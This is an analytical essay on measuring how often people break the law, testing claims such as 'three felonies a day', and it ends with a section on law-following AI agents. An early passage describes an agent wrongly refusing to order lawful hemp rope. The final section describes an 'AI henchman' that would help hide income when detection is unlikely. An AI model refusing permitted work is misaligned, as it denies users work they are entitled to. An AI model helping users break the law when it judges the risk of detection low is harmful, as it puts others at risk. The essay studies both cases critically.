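Many lawful acts look criminal if you overlook the mens rea, the mental state a crime requires. Acetone, the solvent in many nail polish removers, is a "listed chemical" under the Controlled Substances Act, and the act's definition of "distribute" includes delivering one. But 21 U.S.C. § 841 punishes distributing a listed chemical only if the person knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that someone will use it to make an illegal drug. A reader who missed that condition might think it was a crime to lend a friend a bottle of acetone.

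It is easy to make the same mistake with tax offenses. David Gray, another professor in Greenberg's article, includes "failures to report income" in his list of common crimes. The main tax crimes require willfulness, so deliberately hiding income is a crime, but forgetting to report $40 of bank interest is not.

Exceptions are easy to miss when they come after a broad definition. The Controlled Substances Act first defines marijuana as all parts of the cannabis plant, which would seem to include hemp rope. The next paragraph excludes hemp, as well as fiber from the plant's mature stalks. A strictly compliant agent that read only the first paragraph would wrongly refuse to order the rope.

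Treating civil violations as crimes can make a survey greatly overstate how many people commit crimes. Speeding on state highways is a civil violation in Michigan, so if every driver there admitted to it, none of them would be admitting to a crime.

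## Measuring how often people break the criminal law

Researchers measure how often people commit crimes by asking them what they have done, watching what they do, or estimating offenses from records such as shop losses and tax audits. Several surveys suggest that most people have committed a crime at some point. The number of crimes people commit in a year is much less certain, because a few frequent offenders have a large effect on the average.

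### Asking people

In the 1940s James Wallerstein and Clement Wyle gave 1,698 adults in the New York area a questionnaire listing 49 offenses. *What Has Been Learned from Self-Reports about Criminal Careers* (Farrington, 2001), a review for Britain's Home Office, reports that 99 percent of the adults admitted at least one. *Ruth Cavan's Hypothetical Behavioral Continuum* (Williams, 1968), a master's thesis that reproduces some of the results, gives 91 percent for offenses committed after the age of sixteen. Both figures can be right, since some people may have offended only as children.

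Larceny was the most common offense, admitted by 89 percent of the men and 83 percent of the women. Disorderly conduct was nearly as common, at 85 and 76 percent. Among the men, 26 percent admitted auto theft and 11 percent admitted robbery, though some of them may have meant borrowing a car without asking, or taking money from another boy at school. Wallerstein and Wyle conceded that a technical offense "may actually be a relatively harmless act".

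The men admitted an average of 18 offenses in adult life and the women 11. These are probably counts of different offenses rather than incidence, because the questionnaire asked people whether they had committed each offense. A man who stole once and a man who stole every week would each have added one for larceny. We therefore can't work out from these results how many crimes the average New Yorker committed in a year.

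More recent surveys have the same problem of matching a question to the elements of an offense. *Law-abiding majority* (Karstedt and Farrall, 2007) reports on a 2002 survey of 1,807 people aged 25 to 65 in England and Wales. It asked about dishonest acts that respectable people commit as customers, employees and taxpayers, and 61 percent admitted at least one. Better-off people were especially likely to commit these acts.

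| Act | Ever did it | Is it a crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid cash in hand to avoid tax | 34% | Paying cash is lawful, but knowingly helping a trader evade tax may not be |
| Kept the money when given too much change | 32% | Possibly theft, if the person noticed and decided to keep it |
| Took something from work | 18% | Theft if dishonest, but not if the employer allowed it |
| Avoided paying for a TV license | 11% | Usually yes |
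| Failed to disclose faults when selling second-hand goods | 8% | Often not, unless the seller lied |
| Padded an insurance claim | 7% | Yes, if deliberate |

Karstedt and Farrall acknowledge that not all of these acts are illegal. The two most common are among the least clearly illegal, so the share of people who had committed an actual crime on the list could be well below 61 percent. On the other hand, the list leaves out drugs, drunk driving and most other offenses.

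Answers to drug surveys match the legal definition of an offense more closely, because it is hard to use a drug without possessing it. In the federal National Survey on Drug Use and Health for both 2023 and 2024, about a quarter of people aged 12 or older reported using an illicit drug in the past year. Most had used marijuana. Possessing a controlled substance without a prescription is generally a federal misdemeanor for a first offense. But an adult who smokes marijuana at home in Michigan, where state law allows it, breaks only federal law.

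### Forgetting, lying and missing people

The best evidence on forgetting comes from the Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development, which has followed 411 London males since they were eight. When interviewers asked the men at 32 whether they had ever committed each of eight types of offense, 46 percent of those who had admitted one in an earlier interview denied it. Some may have been lying rather than forgetting, and a few may have falsely boasted as teenagers. Kazemian and Farrington's *Comparing the Validity of Prospective, Retrospective, and Official Onset* found that the men's earlier and later accounts of when they began offending agreed least for minor offenses. A survey that asks people once about their whole lives is therefore likely to be least accurate for the minor crimes that matter most to this report.

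People also conceal what they remember. In 1981 Farrington surveyed 433 people aged 17 to 64 and then looked them up in criminal records. Only 10 of the 26 who had convictions admitted having been convicted. Teenagers seem to be more open. In the Cambridge Study, 94 percent of the convicted 18-year-olds told interviewers about their convictions. A sample of 26 is small, but the difference suggests that methods developed for teenagers may work less well for adults.

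Farrington reports that people admit more when they are anonymous or believe that a machine will detect their lies. A British national survey got more admissions when people typed their answers into a computer than when they filled in a paper form.

The people who offend most are often the hardest to survey. Among the Cambridge Study's men, 36 percent of those who were hardest to interview at 18 had convictions, compared with 22 percent of the others. National surveys can miss many more people. Researchers in one British survey of 14- and 15-year-olds reported a response rate of 73 percent, but they found far fewer homes with children of that age than the census predicted. Farrington calculates that if parents were hiding eligible children, the true response rate was 52 percent.

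### Following the same people for decades

Repeated interviews reduce forgetting because people have to remember only the last few years. *Self-Reported and Official Offending from Age 10 to Age 56* reports that over five age ranges up to age 47, 94 percent of the Cambridge Study's men admitted at least one of eight offenses, but only 31 percent were convicted of one. An earlier report, *Criminal Careers Up to Age 50 and Life Success* (Farrington, Coid and colleagues, 2006), found a slightly lower prevalence and counted 39 self-reported offenses for every conviction.

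Most of this offending happened early in life. In *Childhood predictors of successful self-reported delinquents*, Farrington, Bergstrøm and Jolliffe (2023) found that 64 percent of the men had committed burglary, shoplifting, vandalism, theft of a vehicle or theft from a vehicle between ages 10 and 18. Only 11 percent admitted any of these in the later interviews, which covered ages 27 to 32 and 42 to 47. So a lifetime figure of 94 percent can be true even if most middle-aged men commit none of these five crimes for years at a time.

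The men are not typical of the general population, either. They grew up in a working-class part of South London, most were born in 1953, and nearly all were white. The study can't show how often women offend, or how often anyone commits newer crimes such as online fraud.

American studies of young people also show much more offending than official records do. The Pittsburgh Youth Study recorded 22,341 self-reported thefts and violent offenses from one group of boys, who had 1,136 convictions, or about one for every 20 offenses. In a Seattle study of 808 people, 52.8 percent reported an offense at age 21, averaging about 23 offenses each. Only 6.2 percent had an official charge.

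The Seattle figures allow a rough estimate of incidence:

0.528 × 23 ≈ 12 offenses per person

If both figures cover a year, that is about one offense a month. But 21 is close to the age when people offend most, and the total includes drug offenses, which some people commit very often.

### Watching people

Observers don't have to rely on anyone's memory or honesty, but they can usually study only public conduct. In one experiment, researchers gave young people a chance to steal, then compared what the young people did with what they reported. Researchers couldn't do the same for tax fraud or most drug use.

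Speeding is much easier to observe. In 1993 the psychologist John Lamberth studied traffic on the New Jersey Turnpike for defendants who accused the state police of stopping Black drivers because of their race. His team drove at 60 miles per hour, five above the limit, and recorded a vehicle as speeding if it passed them. About 98 percent of roughly 2,000 vehicles were speeding. This helped the defendants because it showed the police could have stopped almost anyone.

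The study measured the share of vehicles speeding at one moment, not how many offenses each driver committed. Someone who stays above the limit for 40 miles could have committed one offense or several, depending on how one counts. Lamberth's figure is also a poor guide to speeding today, partly because New Jersey has since raised the limit on much of the Turnpike to 65.

In the early 2020s, roughly half of drivers told the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that they had driven at least 15 miles per hour over the limit on a freeway in the past month. Because the survey relied on self-reports and used a higher threshold, it doesn't show whether speeding has become less common since 1993.

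The two figures also don't show how many drivers committed a crime, because some states, including New Jersey, treat speeding as a traffic offense rather than a crime.

Observation works well for speeding because a driver's state of mind usually doesn't matter. It works less well for shoplifting, where intent matters. A camera can show a woman leaving a shop with an unpaid-for lipstick in her stroller, but not whether she forgot it was there.

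### Working backwards from records

Victims sometimes keep better records than offenders do. Farrington used retailers' records to estimate how many young people in England and Wales ought to admit shoplifting in a survey:

1. Retailers' reports in the 1990s suggested a minimum of 5 million incidents per year.
2. An average of 1.8 people took part in each incident, so a survey of everyone should produce 9 million admissions.
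3. About two-thirds of the people that shops caught were aged 10 to 29, and half were male. That gives about 3 million admissions for males in this age group.
4. There were about 7.4 million males aged 10 to 29, so each committed an average of 0.4 offenses per year.
5. If each shoplifter did it 2.5 times per year, 16 percent of these males shoplifted.

In two national surveys, only 4.5 percent and 2 percent of young males admitted shoplifting in the past year. A similar calculation for burglary gives an expected 8.3 percent of males, but the surveys found between 0 and 2.4 percent.

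Survey respondents may have lied or forgotten, but the difference could also arise because the surveys missed a small group of frequent thieves. If shoplifters stole 20 times per year on average, only 2 percent of males would need to shoplift to cause the same losses. The retail records are therefore better evidence of how many thefts take place than of how many people steal.

Researchers sometimes try to estimate the total number of offenses by multiplying the number of convictions. A study of boys in Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, shows why one multiplier won't work for every crime. Social workers learned of 6,416 offenses by 101 boys. According to Williams, only 95 of those offenses led to official action.

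| Type of offense | Offenses | Official action | Offenses for each official action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 616 | 68 | 9 |
| Minor | About 4,400 | 27 | About 160 |
| Violations of city ordinances | About 1,400 | 0 | No multiplier works |

The more trivial an offense is, the less useful court records are for estimating how often people commit it. Someone relying on court records would have concluded that these boys never violated an ordinance.

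### The tax gap and use tax

Tax audits show how much tax goes unpaid, but not how many people committed a crime. The Internal Revenue Service projected that taxpayers paid about 85 percent of the federal tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. The remaining 15 percent, about $696 billion, is called the tax gap.

Much of the tax gap comes from things that aren't crimes, such as arithmetic mistakes, misunderstandings of the rules, and taxes that people reported correctly but paid late. Federal tax evasion is a felony only when it is willful.

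We also can't assume that 15 percent of taxpayers cheat, because one business owner who hides $1 million in income can cost the government as much as hundreds of waiters hiding tips. In Wallerstein and Wyle's survey, 57 percent of men admitted tax evasion at some time, but they may have used the term more loosely than a court would.

Use tax is a state tax that people owe when they buy something for use at home and the seller charges no sales tax. Many states include a line for it on the income tax return, but few people enter anything there. Nonpayment was probably very common when online stores often charged no tax. A 2018 Supreme Court ruling let states make many out-of-state sellers collect the tax, so buyers now owe it themselves on fewer purchases.

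A blank use tax line on a state tax return does not prove a crime, because the person may have made no taxable purchases or never heard of use tax. Deliberately leaving a $2,000 sofa off the return could be a crime in many states. To estimate how often that happens, a researcher would need to know what people bought and whether they knew they owed the tax, but state tax returns don't include that information.

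### How 112 million drunk-driving trips divide up

The law professor Sonja Starr told Greenberg that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had found 112 million self-reported episodes of drunk driving in one year. That sounds like a crime that most adults commit regularly. Greenberg's article implies that there were about 227 million Americans over 20, so the average is:

112 million ÷ 227 million ≈ 0.49 episodes per adult per year

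This is roughly one episode per adult every two years. Most people drove drunk much less often, because a small group accounted for most of the episodes. In the CDC's analysis of a 2010 survey, the 4.5 percent of adults who binge drank at least four times a month accounted for 55 percent of the episodes.

| Group | Share of adults | Share of episodes | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent binge drinkers | 4.5% | 55% | About 6 per year |
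| Everyone else | 95.5% | 45% | About 1 every 4 years |

Even the average for everyone else is too high for most of them, because it combines people who sometimes drive after drinking with people who don't drink or don't drive. Only 1.8 percent of adults reported an episode in the 30 days before the survey. The CDC multiplied those monthly reports by twelve to get the annual figure, so someone who drove drunk during the year but not in those 30 days was counted as zero. The survey is therefore less useful for estimating how many people drive drunk at least once a year.

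The total also varies a lot between surveys. The same method gave 186 million episodes for 2016 and 147 million for 2018. The survey asked people whether they had driven after "perhaps too much to drink", which is not the legal test. In most states it is a crime to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or higher, or while impaired at a lower level. A cautious person might report a legal drive after two glasses of wine, and a heavy drinker who felt fine at 0.10 percent might not report an illegal one.

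Other crimes are similarly concentrated. In a British survey of people aged 14 to 25, most reported no offense in the previous year, and 22 percent of the offenders committed 73 percent of the offenses. Farrington and colleagues report that 7 percent of the men in the Cambridge Study had more than half of the convictions.

### The claim that 70 percent of adults have committed an imprisonable crime

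In December 2014, after a New York police officer killed Eric Garner while arresting him for allegedly selling loose cigarettes, the Yale law professor Stephen Carter wrote a column about the dangers of having too many laws, which Gulf News republished as *Law puts all Americans in same danger as Eric Garner*. Carter writes that Douglas Husak "cites estimates" that over 70 percent of adults in the United States have at some time done something punishable by imprisonment. He does not explain who made the estimates or how.

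Others soon made the claim stronger. A column in The Washington Post added that people had "usually unwittingly" committed these crimes. The Week's *An estimated 70 percent of Americans have committed a jail-worthy crime* told readers that most of them had no idea they had broken the law. Carter had complained that citizens can't easily find out what the law is, but he hadn't claimed that most offenders were unaware of their crimes. People knowingly commit many of the crimes behind the figure, such as using illegal drugs.

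Greenberg, who checked Carter's claim for the website PolitiFact, asked Husak to defend the number. Husak confirmed that Carter had quoted him accurately and gave two kinds of evidence. The first was a spouse bringing someone a prescribed painkiller, which is in fact lawful. The second was drug use. In a 2012 federal survey, a majority of each age group born after 1950 reported having tried illegal drugs. Greenberg puts this at about 84 million people, or 37 percent of those over 20.

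Drug use thus provides about half of the 70 percent. The rest can be estimated from the same figures:

- Seventy percent of 227 million adults is about 159 million.
- Subtracting the 84 million who had used drugs leaves 75 million more offenders to find.
- There were about 143 million adults left, so about 52 percent of them would need to have committed some other imprisonable crime.

That seems plausible for a whole lifetime, especially since the crimes could include drunk driving, shoplifting and deliberate tax fraud. But adding the drunk drivers to the drug users would double-count the many people who are both. Carter also mentions studies suggesting that more than half of young people download music illegally, and calls this a federal crime. Most personal downloading is only a civil violation, so it adds much less to the total than he suggests.

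The law professors Greenberg consulted mostly found the figure reasonable. David Gray thought it was too low, and Jeffrey Fagan said he had committed imprisonable offenses while fishing. Robert Weisberg called the number "unknowable" but plausible. Laurie Levenson thought it exaggerated how many Americans were at real risk of prosecution and imprisonment. PolitiFact rated the claim "Mostly True".

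The law professors who agree that 70 percent sounds right are relying on informed judgment rather than measurement. The self-report studies offer some independent support, since over 90 percent of people in two of them admitted an offense. But neither sample represents American adults today, and some of the offenses may not have carried a prison term.

Even if the figure is correct, it is a lifetime prevalence and shows very little about frequency. Suppose that 70 percent of adults each commit exactly one such crime over 40 years:

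0.7 ÷ 40 = 0.0175 crimes per adult per year

That would be one crime per adult every 57 years. The claim would also be true if the same 70 percent committed a crime every day, so it does not support the figure of three felonies a day.

### Comparing the rates

The table lists the main measurements. For the British studies, the last column gives the grade that similar conduct would usually have in the United States. States define crimes differently, as Husak notes in *Six Questions About Overcriminalization*, so these grades don't hold everywhere.

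| Offense and group | Measure | Period | Rate | Usual grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 49 offenses, New York adults | Self-report | After age 16 | 91% | Varies |
| Any of eight offenses, London men | Repeated self-reports | Five age ranges up to 47 | 94% | Varies |
| Any offense, young adults in Seattle | Self-report | At age 21, probably the past year | 53%; about 12 offenses per person | Varies |
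| Any dishonest act on Karstedt and Farrall's list | Self-report | Lifetime | 61% | Varies; some acts are lawful |
| Padding an insurance claim, England and Wales | Self-report | Lifetime | 7% | Felony or misdemeanor, often depending on the amount |
| Illicit drug use, Americans aged 12 or older | Self-report | One year | About 25% | Usually a misdemeanor for possession; marijuana is legal under some states' laws |
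| Drunk driving, American adults | Self-report | One year | 0.49 episodes per adult | Usually a misdemeanor for a first offense |
| Speeding, New Jersey Turnpike | Observation | The moment a vehicle was observed | About 98% of vehicles | Neither in New Jersey; a misdemeanor in Texas |
| Shoplifting, males aged 10 to 29, England and Wales | Estimate from retailers' records | One year | 0.4 offenses per person | Usually a misdemeanor for inexpensive goods |
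| Burglary, males aged 10 to 29, England and Wales | Estimate from a victim survey | One year | 0.2 offenses per person | Usually a felony |
| Federal tax not paid voluntarily and on time | Estimate based largely on audits | 2022 tax year | About 15% of the tax owed | Neither for honest mistakes; a felony for willful evasion |
| Unpaid use tax | State tax returns | One year | No reliable rate of offending | Neither for honest mistakes; possibly a crime if deliberate |
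| Any imprisonable crime, American adults | Judgment based partly on surveys | Lifetime | More than 70% | Felony or misdemeanor |

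## Testing the claim of three felonies a day

No measured rate of offending comes close to three felonies a day, or 1,095 a year. Even the young adults in the Seattle study reported only about 12 offenses each, probably over a year. The three-a-day figure comes from *Three Felonies a Day: How the Feds Target the Innocent* (2009), in which Harvey Silverglate, a Massachusetts defense lawyer, criticizes how federal prosecutors use vague laws but does not set out to measure how often people break them.

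### What Silverglate wrote

Encounter Books' page for the paperback of *Three Felonies A Day* (2011) describes an "average professional" who works, eats dinner and goes to sleep unaware of having "likely committed several federal crimes that day". This claim is narrower than the popular version, because most Americans are not professionals, and weaker, because a federal crime can be a misdemeanor or an infraction. The book's introduction has a very similar sentence on page xxxvi, but it begins "it is only a slight exaggeration to say", as a reader pointed out in a comment on a 2019 post at Econlib, an economics site.

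Silverglate's book is titled *Three Felonies a Day*, but he seems to give no calculation for the number. The economist David Henderson, who recommends the book, says in his Econlib post that he looked at every page, though he skimmed some, and found nothing to back up the title.

Silverglate hedged in his other writing too. Before the book came out, he wrote in *Silly Putty of the Law*, published in The New York Sun, that an average law-abiding citizen may commit "multiple arguable felonies" in a day. In 2009 he ended a series of posts for the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, by joking that people who commit "three arguable felonies each day" should make them worthwhile. An arguable felony is an act that a prosecutor could argue is a felony, though the argument may be wrong.

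Silverglate told Chapin (2009), in the interview *Entrapped in the Labyrinth*, that he had done no quantitative study of how many federal convicts were innocent. That is a different question from how many felonies people commit a day, but his answer suggests that the book is not a quantitative study. He also said that state criminal justice systems mostly do not have the problem he describes, so his argument leaves out state law, which most American prosecutions fall under.

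FIRE, a civil liberties group that Silverglate co-founded, kept the qualifications "professional" and "arguably" in its notice of the book, but others soon dropped them. Schneier on Security's *The Problem of Vague Laws* opens with "the average American", and Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Three Felonies a Day* attributes to Silverglate the view that regular citizens unwittingly commit an average of three crimes a day.

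### Two of the prosecutions

Most of the book describes federal prosecutions that Silverglate considers unjust. He groups them by the defendants' occupations, such as politics, medicine, finance, accounting, law and journalism.

Silverglate's first chapter is about Raul Martinez, the mayor of Hialeah, Florida. In April 1990 prosecutors charged him with extortion and racketeering conspiracy in a 64-page indictment. They alleged that developers who needed zoning approvals had let him have land cheaply. One developer, city council member Silvio Cardoso, gave him a plot in a project that needed a zoning variance. Martinez declared the plot as income and later sold it for $45,000.

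Cardoso testified under a grant of immunity that Martinez had never threatened him and that they had never discussed any favor in return. But he also said he expected the gift to benefit him "politically, and economically in the future". Silverglate suspects a political motive for the prosecution. Martinez had been a likely candidate for a seat in Congress, and the wife of the U.S. attorney whose office prosecuted him later won that seat. The U.S. attorney said he had stepped aside from the case.

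An appeals court overturned Martinez's conviction in the first trial. In the second, jurors voted 11 to 1 to acquit him, and the third also ended without a conviction.

The law on extortion by officials was unsettled for part of this time. In 1992 the Supreme Court held in *Evans v. United States* that an official can commit extortion without threatening anyone, by accepting a payment he knows is in return for official acts. Under that rule, Martinez's guilt depended on why he thought he was being given the land. A reasonable person could suspect him or believe him, but few professionals receive land from people whose projects need their approval.

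Steven Kurtz, an art professor at the State University of New York at Buffalo who used harmless bacteria in his artwork, is closer to an average professional. When an ambulance came for his dying wife, the crew noticed his laboratory equipment, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. Prosecutors charged him with fraud instead. They alleged that a scientist had ordered the bacteria from a supplier as if for his own laboratory and then gave them to Kurtz.

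Silverglate says academics routinely engage in this kind of transaction. The scientist pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but in 2008 a federal judge dismissed the indictment against Kurtz because the alleged facts did not amount to fraud.

### From vague laws to daily felonies

The argument behind the title has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Federal criminal laws are numerous, and many of them are vague.
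2. Prosecutors can therefore fit them to ordinary conduct.
3. So ordinary people commit federal felonies every day.

The first premise is true, and the second is partly true, since prosecutors did charge Kurtz. But the conclusion does not follow, because a prosecutor needs only probable cause to charge someone, so a charge does not show that the facts meet every element of a crime. The premises also do not establish how often people commit felonies. If prosecutors could find one felony in everyone's past, both premises would be true even if nobody committed a felony today.

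Silverglate's subtitle, "How the Feds Target the Innocent", makes the problem worse, because if the defendants were innocent, their conduct adds nothing to the number of felonies. He told Chapin that they were innocent "of any crime properly defined", meaning that they did what prosecutors alleged but that it should not have been criminal. This explanation fits William Cintolo, a Boston lawyer who went to prison for obstruction over his work for organized crime figures, because an appeals court upheld his conviction, but it does not fit Kurtz, whose alleged conduct was not a crime under the fraud statutes.

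The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, another of Silverglate's examples, falls in between. A jury convicted it of obstruction for shredding documents about its client Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict even if the firm had committed no crime. The ruling did not settle whether a properly instructed jury would have convicted the firm.

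The table follows an invented accountant through a working day.

| What she does | Offense a prosecutor might consider | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phones her husband with a false excuse for being late | Wire fraud | No crime, because she is not trying to obtain money or property |
| Checks baseball scores on an office computer, against company policy | Computer fraud | No crime, because she is allowed to use the computer |
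| Deletes old email on the firm's usual schedule | Obstruction of a federal investigation | No crime unless she intends to obstruct one |
| Emails a deliberately inflated expense claim to an office in another state | Wire fraud | A felony, even if the amount is small |

Only the expense claim is a felony, and she would know that she was cheating. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, so it is hard to commit without noticing.

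Computer fraud used to be the best candidate for a crime that people commit daily without knowing it. The Laboratorium's *My Career as a Bulk Downloader* (2013) lists acts that the Justice Department's broad reading of the law would have covered, such as using a workplace computer to check sports scores or letting someone else use your account. Many people did such things every day. But a first offense was usually a misdemeanor even under that reading, much of which the Supreme Court rejected in 2021.

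A few prolific scammers could also raise the average greatly, since courts generally treat each interstate transmission in a wire fraud as a separate offense. An average raised this way would not support Silverglate's claim, which is about an ordinary professional's day.

### The critics

The example of the accountant's call to her husband comes from Scott Greenfield, a criminal defense lawyer who reviewed the book on his blog, Simple Justice. He liked the premise and hoped to learn whether lying to a spouse about being late for dinner could count as three wire frauds. Instead, he read about a mayor with cheap land, doctors accused of overprescribing and a gossip columnist. He concluded that the book "essentially disproves its thesis", because he saw no sign in it that the government prosecutes ordinary people for innocuous conduct. In nearly every case, he thought, the conduct seemed suspect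 enough to set it apart from what ordinary people do.

This is a strong objection to the book as a warning about prosecutors, but a weaker one to the claim that people commit three felonies a day, because they could do so without anyone charging them.

Henderson objects to the number. He first complained about the title at Econlib in 2016, after seeing well-informed people on Facebook say Silverglate had shown that the average American commits three felonies a day. He thought some readers who might otherwise sympathize would feel cheated. In 2019 he compared the title to a man with $1 million implying that he had $30 million.

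Henderson's own estimates are no firmer, and he gave no method for them. In 2016 he guessed that more than half of American adults are unknowingly felons and that the rate is closer to three felonies a year. In 2019 he guessed three a month, twelve times as many.

His readers offered better interpretations of the title. One doubted that anyone could measure the rate and noted that professionals face more regulation and reporting requirements than other people. Another recalled that attempts to justify the number counted a lasting condition as a new felony each day. By that count, a man with three unregistered machine guns in his garage commits three felonies a day. But courts generally treat uninterrupted possession of an item as one offense, no matter how long it lasts.

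Fawbush, writing for the legal information site FindLaw in 2026, calls the claim "more rhetorical than statistical" and says that no rigorous study supports it. He thinks the federal rules behind it probably have more to do with corporate law than with most people's daily lives. He also reports a concern that telling people they are all felons encourages fatalism, which makes it less likely that anyone will examine and fix individual statutes.

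For comparison, Fawbush states that each year about 0.35 percent of people are convicted of violent crimes and 1.8 percent are convicted of property crimes. These figures look more like the FBI's rates of reported offenses than rates of conviction. Either way, they are weak evidence of how often people commit the white-collar and regulatory felonies that Silverglate has in mind.

### The defenses

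The simplest defense is that the title is a figure of speech. One of Henderson's readers had always understood it that way, but Henderson replied that many other people had not. The defense works for Silverglate, at least if "a slight exaggeration" understates how much the title exaggerates, but it doesn't work for anyone who cites the title as a statistic.

A more serious defense is that vague laws do harm even when nobody breaks them. Silverglate describes a corruption investigation in Boston in the early 1980s, when lawyers for potential witnesses and targets met weekly to compare notes. One of them passed on an informal warning that the government considered the meetings a possible obstruction of justice. No charges followed, but the warning gave lawyers a reason to stay away from the next meeting, whether or not attending was a crime. The law professor Glenn Reynolds, who cites Silverglate,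 likewise argues that the large number of laws increases prosecutors' discretion.

This argument doesn't depend on a daily rate. In a statement on overcriminalization, Malcolm (2013) made a version of it without one, saying that anyone who looked hard enough would probably find that "we're all criminals".

Alex Kozinski, then a federal appeals judge, and Misha Tseytlin went further in an essay called "You're (Probably) a Federal Criminal". They argue that most Americans are criminals who either don't know it or expect never to face prosecution. Somin (2009), in *If You're Reading This, You're Probably a Federal Criminal*, summarizes their examples, which vary in strength:

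- **Illegal drugs.** This is their best example, since nearly half of Americans have used them. But most users know that they are breaking the law.
- **Unpaid taxes.** Somin includes people who underpay by accident, but the main tax crimes require willfulness.
- **Poor work.** The fraud statutes covered depriving an employer or customer of "honest services", which prosecutors could stretch to professionals who did their jobs badly. In 2010 the Supreme Court limited this offense to bribes and kickbacks.
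- **Wildlife rules.** A group of businessmen went to prison for breaking a Honduran fishing regulation that Honduras itself said was invalid. The case is alarming, but few people are in the seafood trade.

Kozinski and Tseytlin's claim, like the claim that 70 percent of adults have committed an imprisonable crime, is about how many people have ever committed a crime, so it is equally weak evidence of how many crimes a person commits per day.

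The law professor Tim Wu (2007) began his Slate magazine series *American Lawbreaking* by describing a game that federal prosecutors in New York used to play. Someone named a celebrity, such as Mother Teresa or John Lennon, and the junior prosecutors had to think of a plausible crime to charge that person with. They looked for obscure offenses with long sentences, such as "false pretenses on the high seas".

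The game illustrates how many charges prosecutors can choose from, but it is poor evidence of how often people offend, because the players could search a celebrity's whole life for one crime and didn't have to prove it against a defense lawyer. Wu also writes that full enforcement would put everyone in prison for crimes such as injuring a mail bag. But that offense, section 1706 of Title 18, requires an intent to steal the mail or make it insecure, which most people have never had.

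The rest of Wu's series is more useful for estimating frequency because it concerns laws that people routinely break while officials look away. Overlawyered's *A Nation of Lawbreakers* (2007) lists the series' subjects as recreational drugs, obscene material, copyright infringement by ordinary users, and immigration. But as Wu points out, everyone involved in these cases knows that the law is being broken, whereas Silverglate's professional does not.

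### Testing the number

Suppose there are 40 million professionals in the United States, a round number chosen for illustration. At three felonies a day each, they would commit:

40 million × 1,095 = 43.8 billion felonies per year

Counting only 250 working days would lower this to 30 billion.

Klein and Grobey (2012), in *Debunking Claims of Over-Federalization of Criminal Law*, make it possible to estimate the number of federal defendants. They report that 148 people faced carjacking charges in 2010 and made up 0.15 percent of the total:

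148 ÷ 0.0015 ≈ 99,000 defendants

This figure is old, but the total would have to change enormously to affect the comparison. The table also applies Henderson's two guesses to the same 40 million people, although he was guessing about Americans in general.

| Assumed rate | Felonies per person per year | Felonies by 40 million people | Felonies for each federal defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three a day | 1,095 | 43.8 billion | About 440,000 |
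| Three a month | 36 | 1.44 billion | About 15,000 |
| Three a year | 3 | 120 million | About 1,200 |

The comparison does not disprove the claim, because unnoticed felonies are never prosecuted. Still, 440,000 felonies per defendant is a very high ratio for serious crimes, compared with 39 offenses per conviction in the Cambridge Study.

The number of defendants is better evidence of the average risk of prosecution. Even if every federal defendant were a professional, only about 1 professional in 400 would face charges each year. The real figure must be much lower, because Klein and Grobey found that 59 percent of defendants in 2011 were in drug and immigration cases. Another 13 percent were in fraud cases, which are closer to Silverglate's subject. Klein and Grobey found no prosecutions for misusing the image of Smokey Bear, an offense that critics of federal law often cite. In *The Structure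 of Criminal Federalism*, Blondel similarly finds that federal enforcement has stayed tiny for a century, even though federal law could reach almost anything.

A low average risk does not fully address Silverglate's concern about whom prosecutors choose. A mayor with powerful opponents may face a risk much higher than 1 in 400.

### An itemized day

Tehranian's *Infringement Nation* (2007) counts at least 83 copyright infringements in a single day for a fictional law professor named John. The list in Digital Scholarship's *Infringement Nation* includes twenty emails, three legal articles, five photographs, a poem, a painting, and fifty notes and drawings. The emails count because John's replies automatically reproduce the messages he is answering, as C4SIF's *We Are All Copyright Criminals* (2011) explains.

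Tehranian calculates John's liability as follows:

83 × $150,000 = $12.45 million per day

$12.45 million × 365 ≈ $4.544 billion per year

The $150,000 is the most a court can award, without proof of the owner's losses, for willfully infringing one work. Such awards are generally available only if the owner registered the work before the infringement began, and hardly anyone registers their emails. A reader at the Digital Media Law Project (2007) objected that Tehranian had also assumed that fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent, would not apply.

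Tehranian's figures describe civil liability, though he mentions possible criminal charges in passing. Techdirt's *How Many Times A Day Do You Violate Copyright Laws* quotes him as writing that one must either "irrationally conclude that John is a criminal infringer" or decide that copyright law doesn't mean what it appears to say. But John could also infringe copyright without committing a crime, since replying to an email would rarely meet the conditions for criminal infringement.

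Nobody appears to have published a list like John's for felonies. Silverglate describes prosecutions, Kozinski and Tseytlin list types of crime, and Wu writes about laws that officials let people break. A list of one day's felonies would have to name the statute behind each one and show that the facts met every element, including the mental ones. Readers could then strike out the entries that failed, as Tehranian's critic did with fair use. For a typical professional, the list would probably be empty on most days, because the felonies that professionals are most likely to commit, such as fraud and tax evasion, require deliberate dishonesty.

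## Choosing which laws an AI agent must obey and how strictly

How often a law-abiding AI agent refuses requests depends on which laws it must obey, whether it may help users break them, and what it does when the law is unclear. The main proposal for such agents leaves most of these choices open.

### The law-following proposal

*Law-Following AI* starts from agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as employees and brokers. They have to follow instructions, but only lawful ones. An accountant whose employer tells her to falsify the books has no duty to do it, and she is personally liable if she does. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to work the same way, serving their users loyally but refusing to break the law for them.

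They contrast this with an "AI henchman", an agent that obeys the law only when breaking it could hurt its user. A henchman would still obey many laws. If asked to hide a company's income, it might refuse because an audit was likely but agree if the chance of getting caught was small, while a law-following agent would refuse in both cases.

Under the proposal, the agent would read statutes and court decisions for itself and consult human lawyers in hard cases, rather than have each law programmed into it. It would have legal duties but wouldn't need legal rights. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to how the law treats corporations. States allow people to form corporations only for lawful purposes, and directors violate their duty to a corporation if they deliberately make it break the law.

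O'Keefe and colleagues focus on government partly because legal immunity often protects officials from lawsuits. They are unsure when the law should require private users to have law-following agents. Their proposal is therefore strongest for government agents. The objection that ordinary life is full of technical crimes applies least to these agents, since one that processes benefit claims for a state would rarely get a request about feathers or mailboxes.

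### Which laws to include

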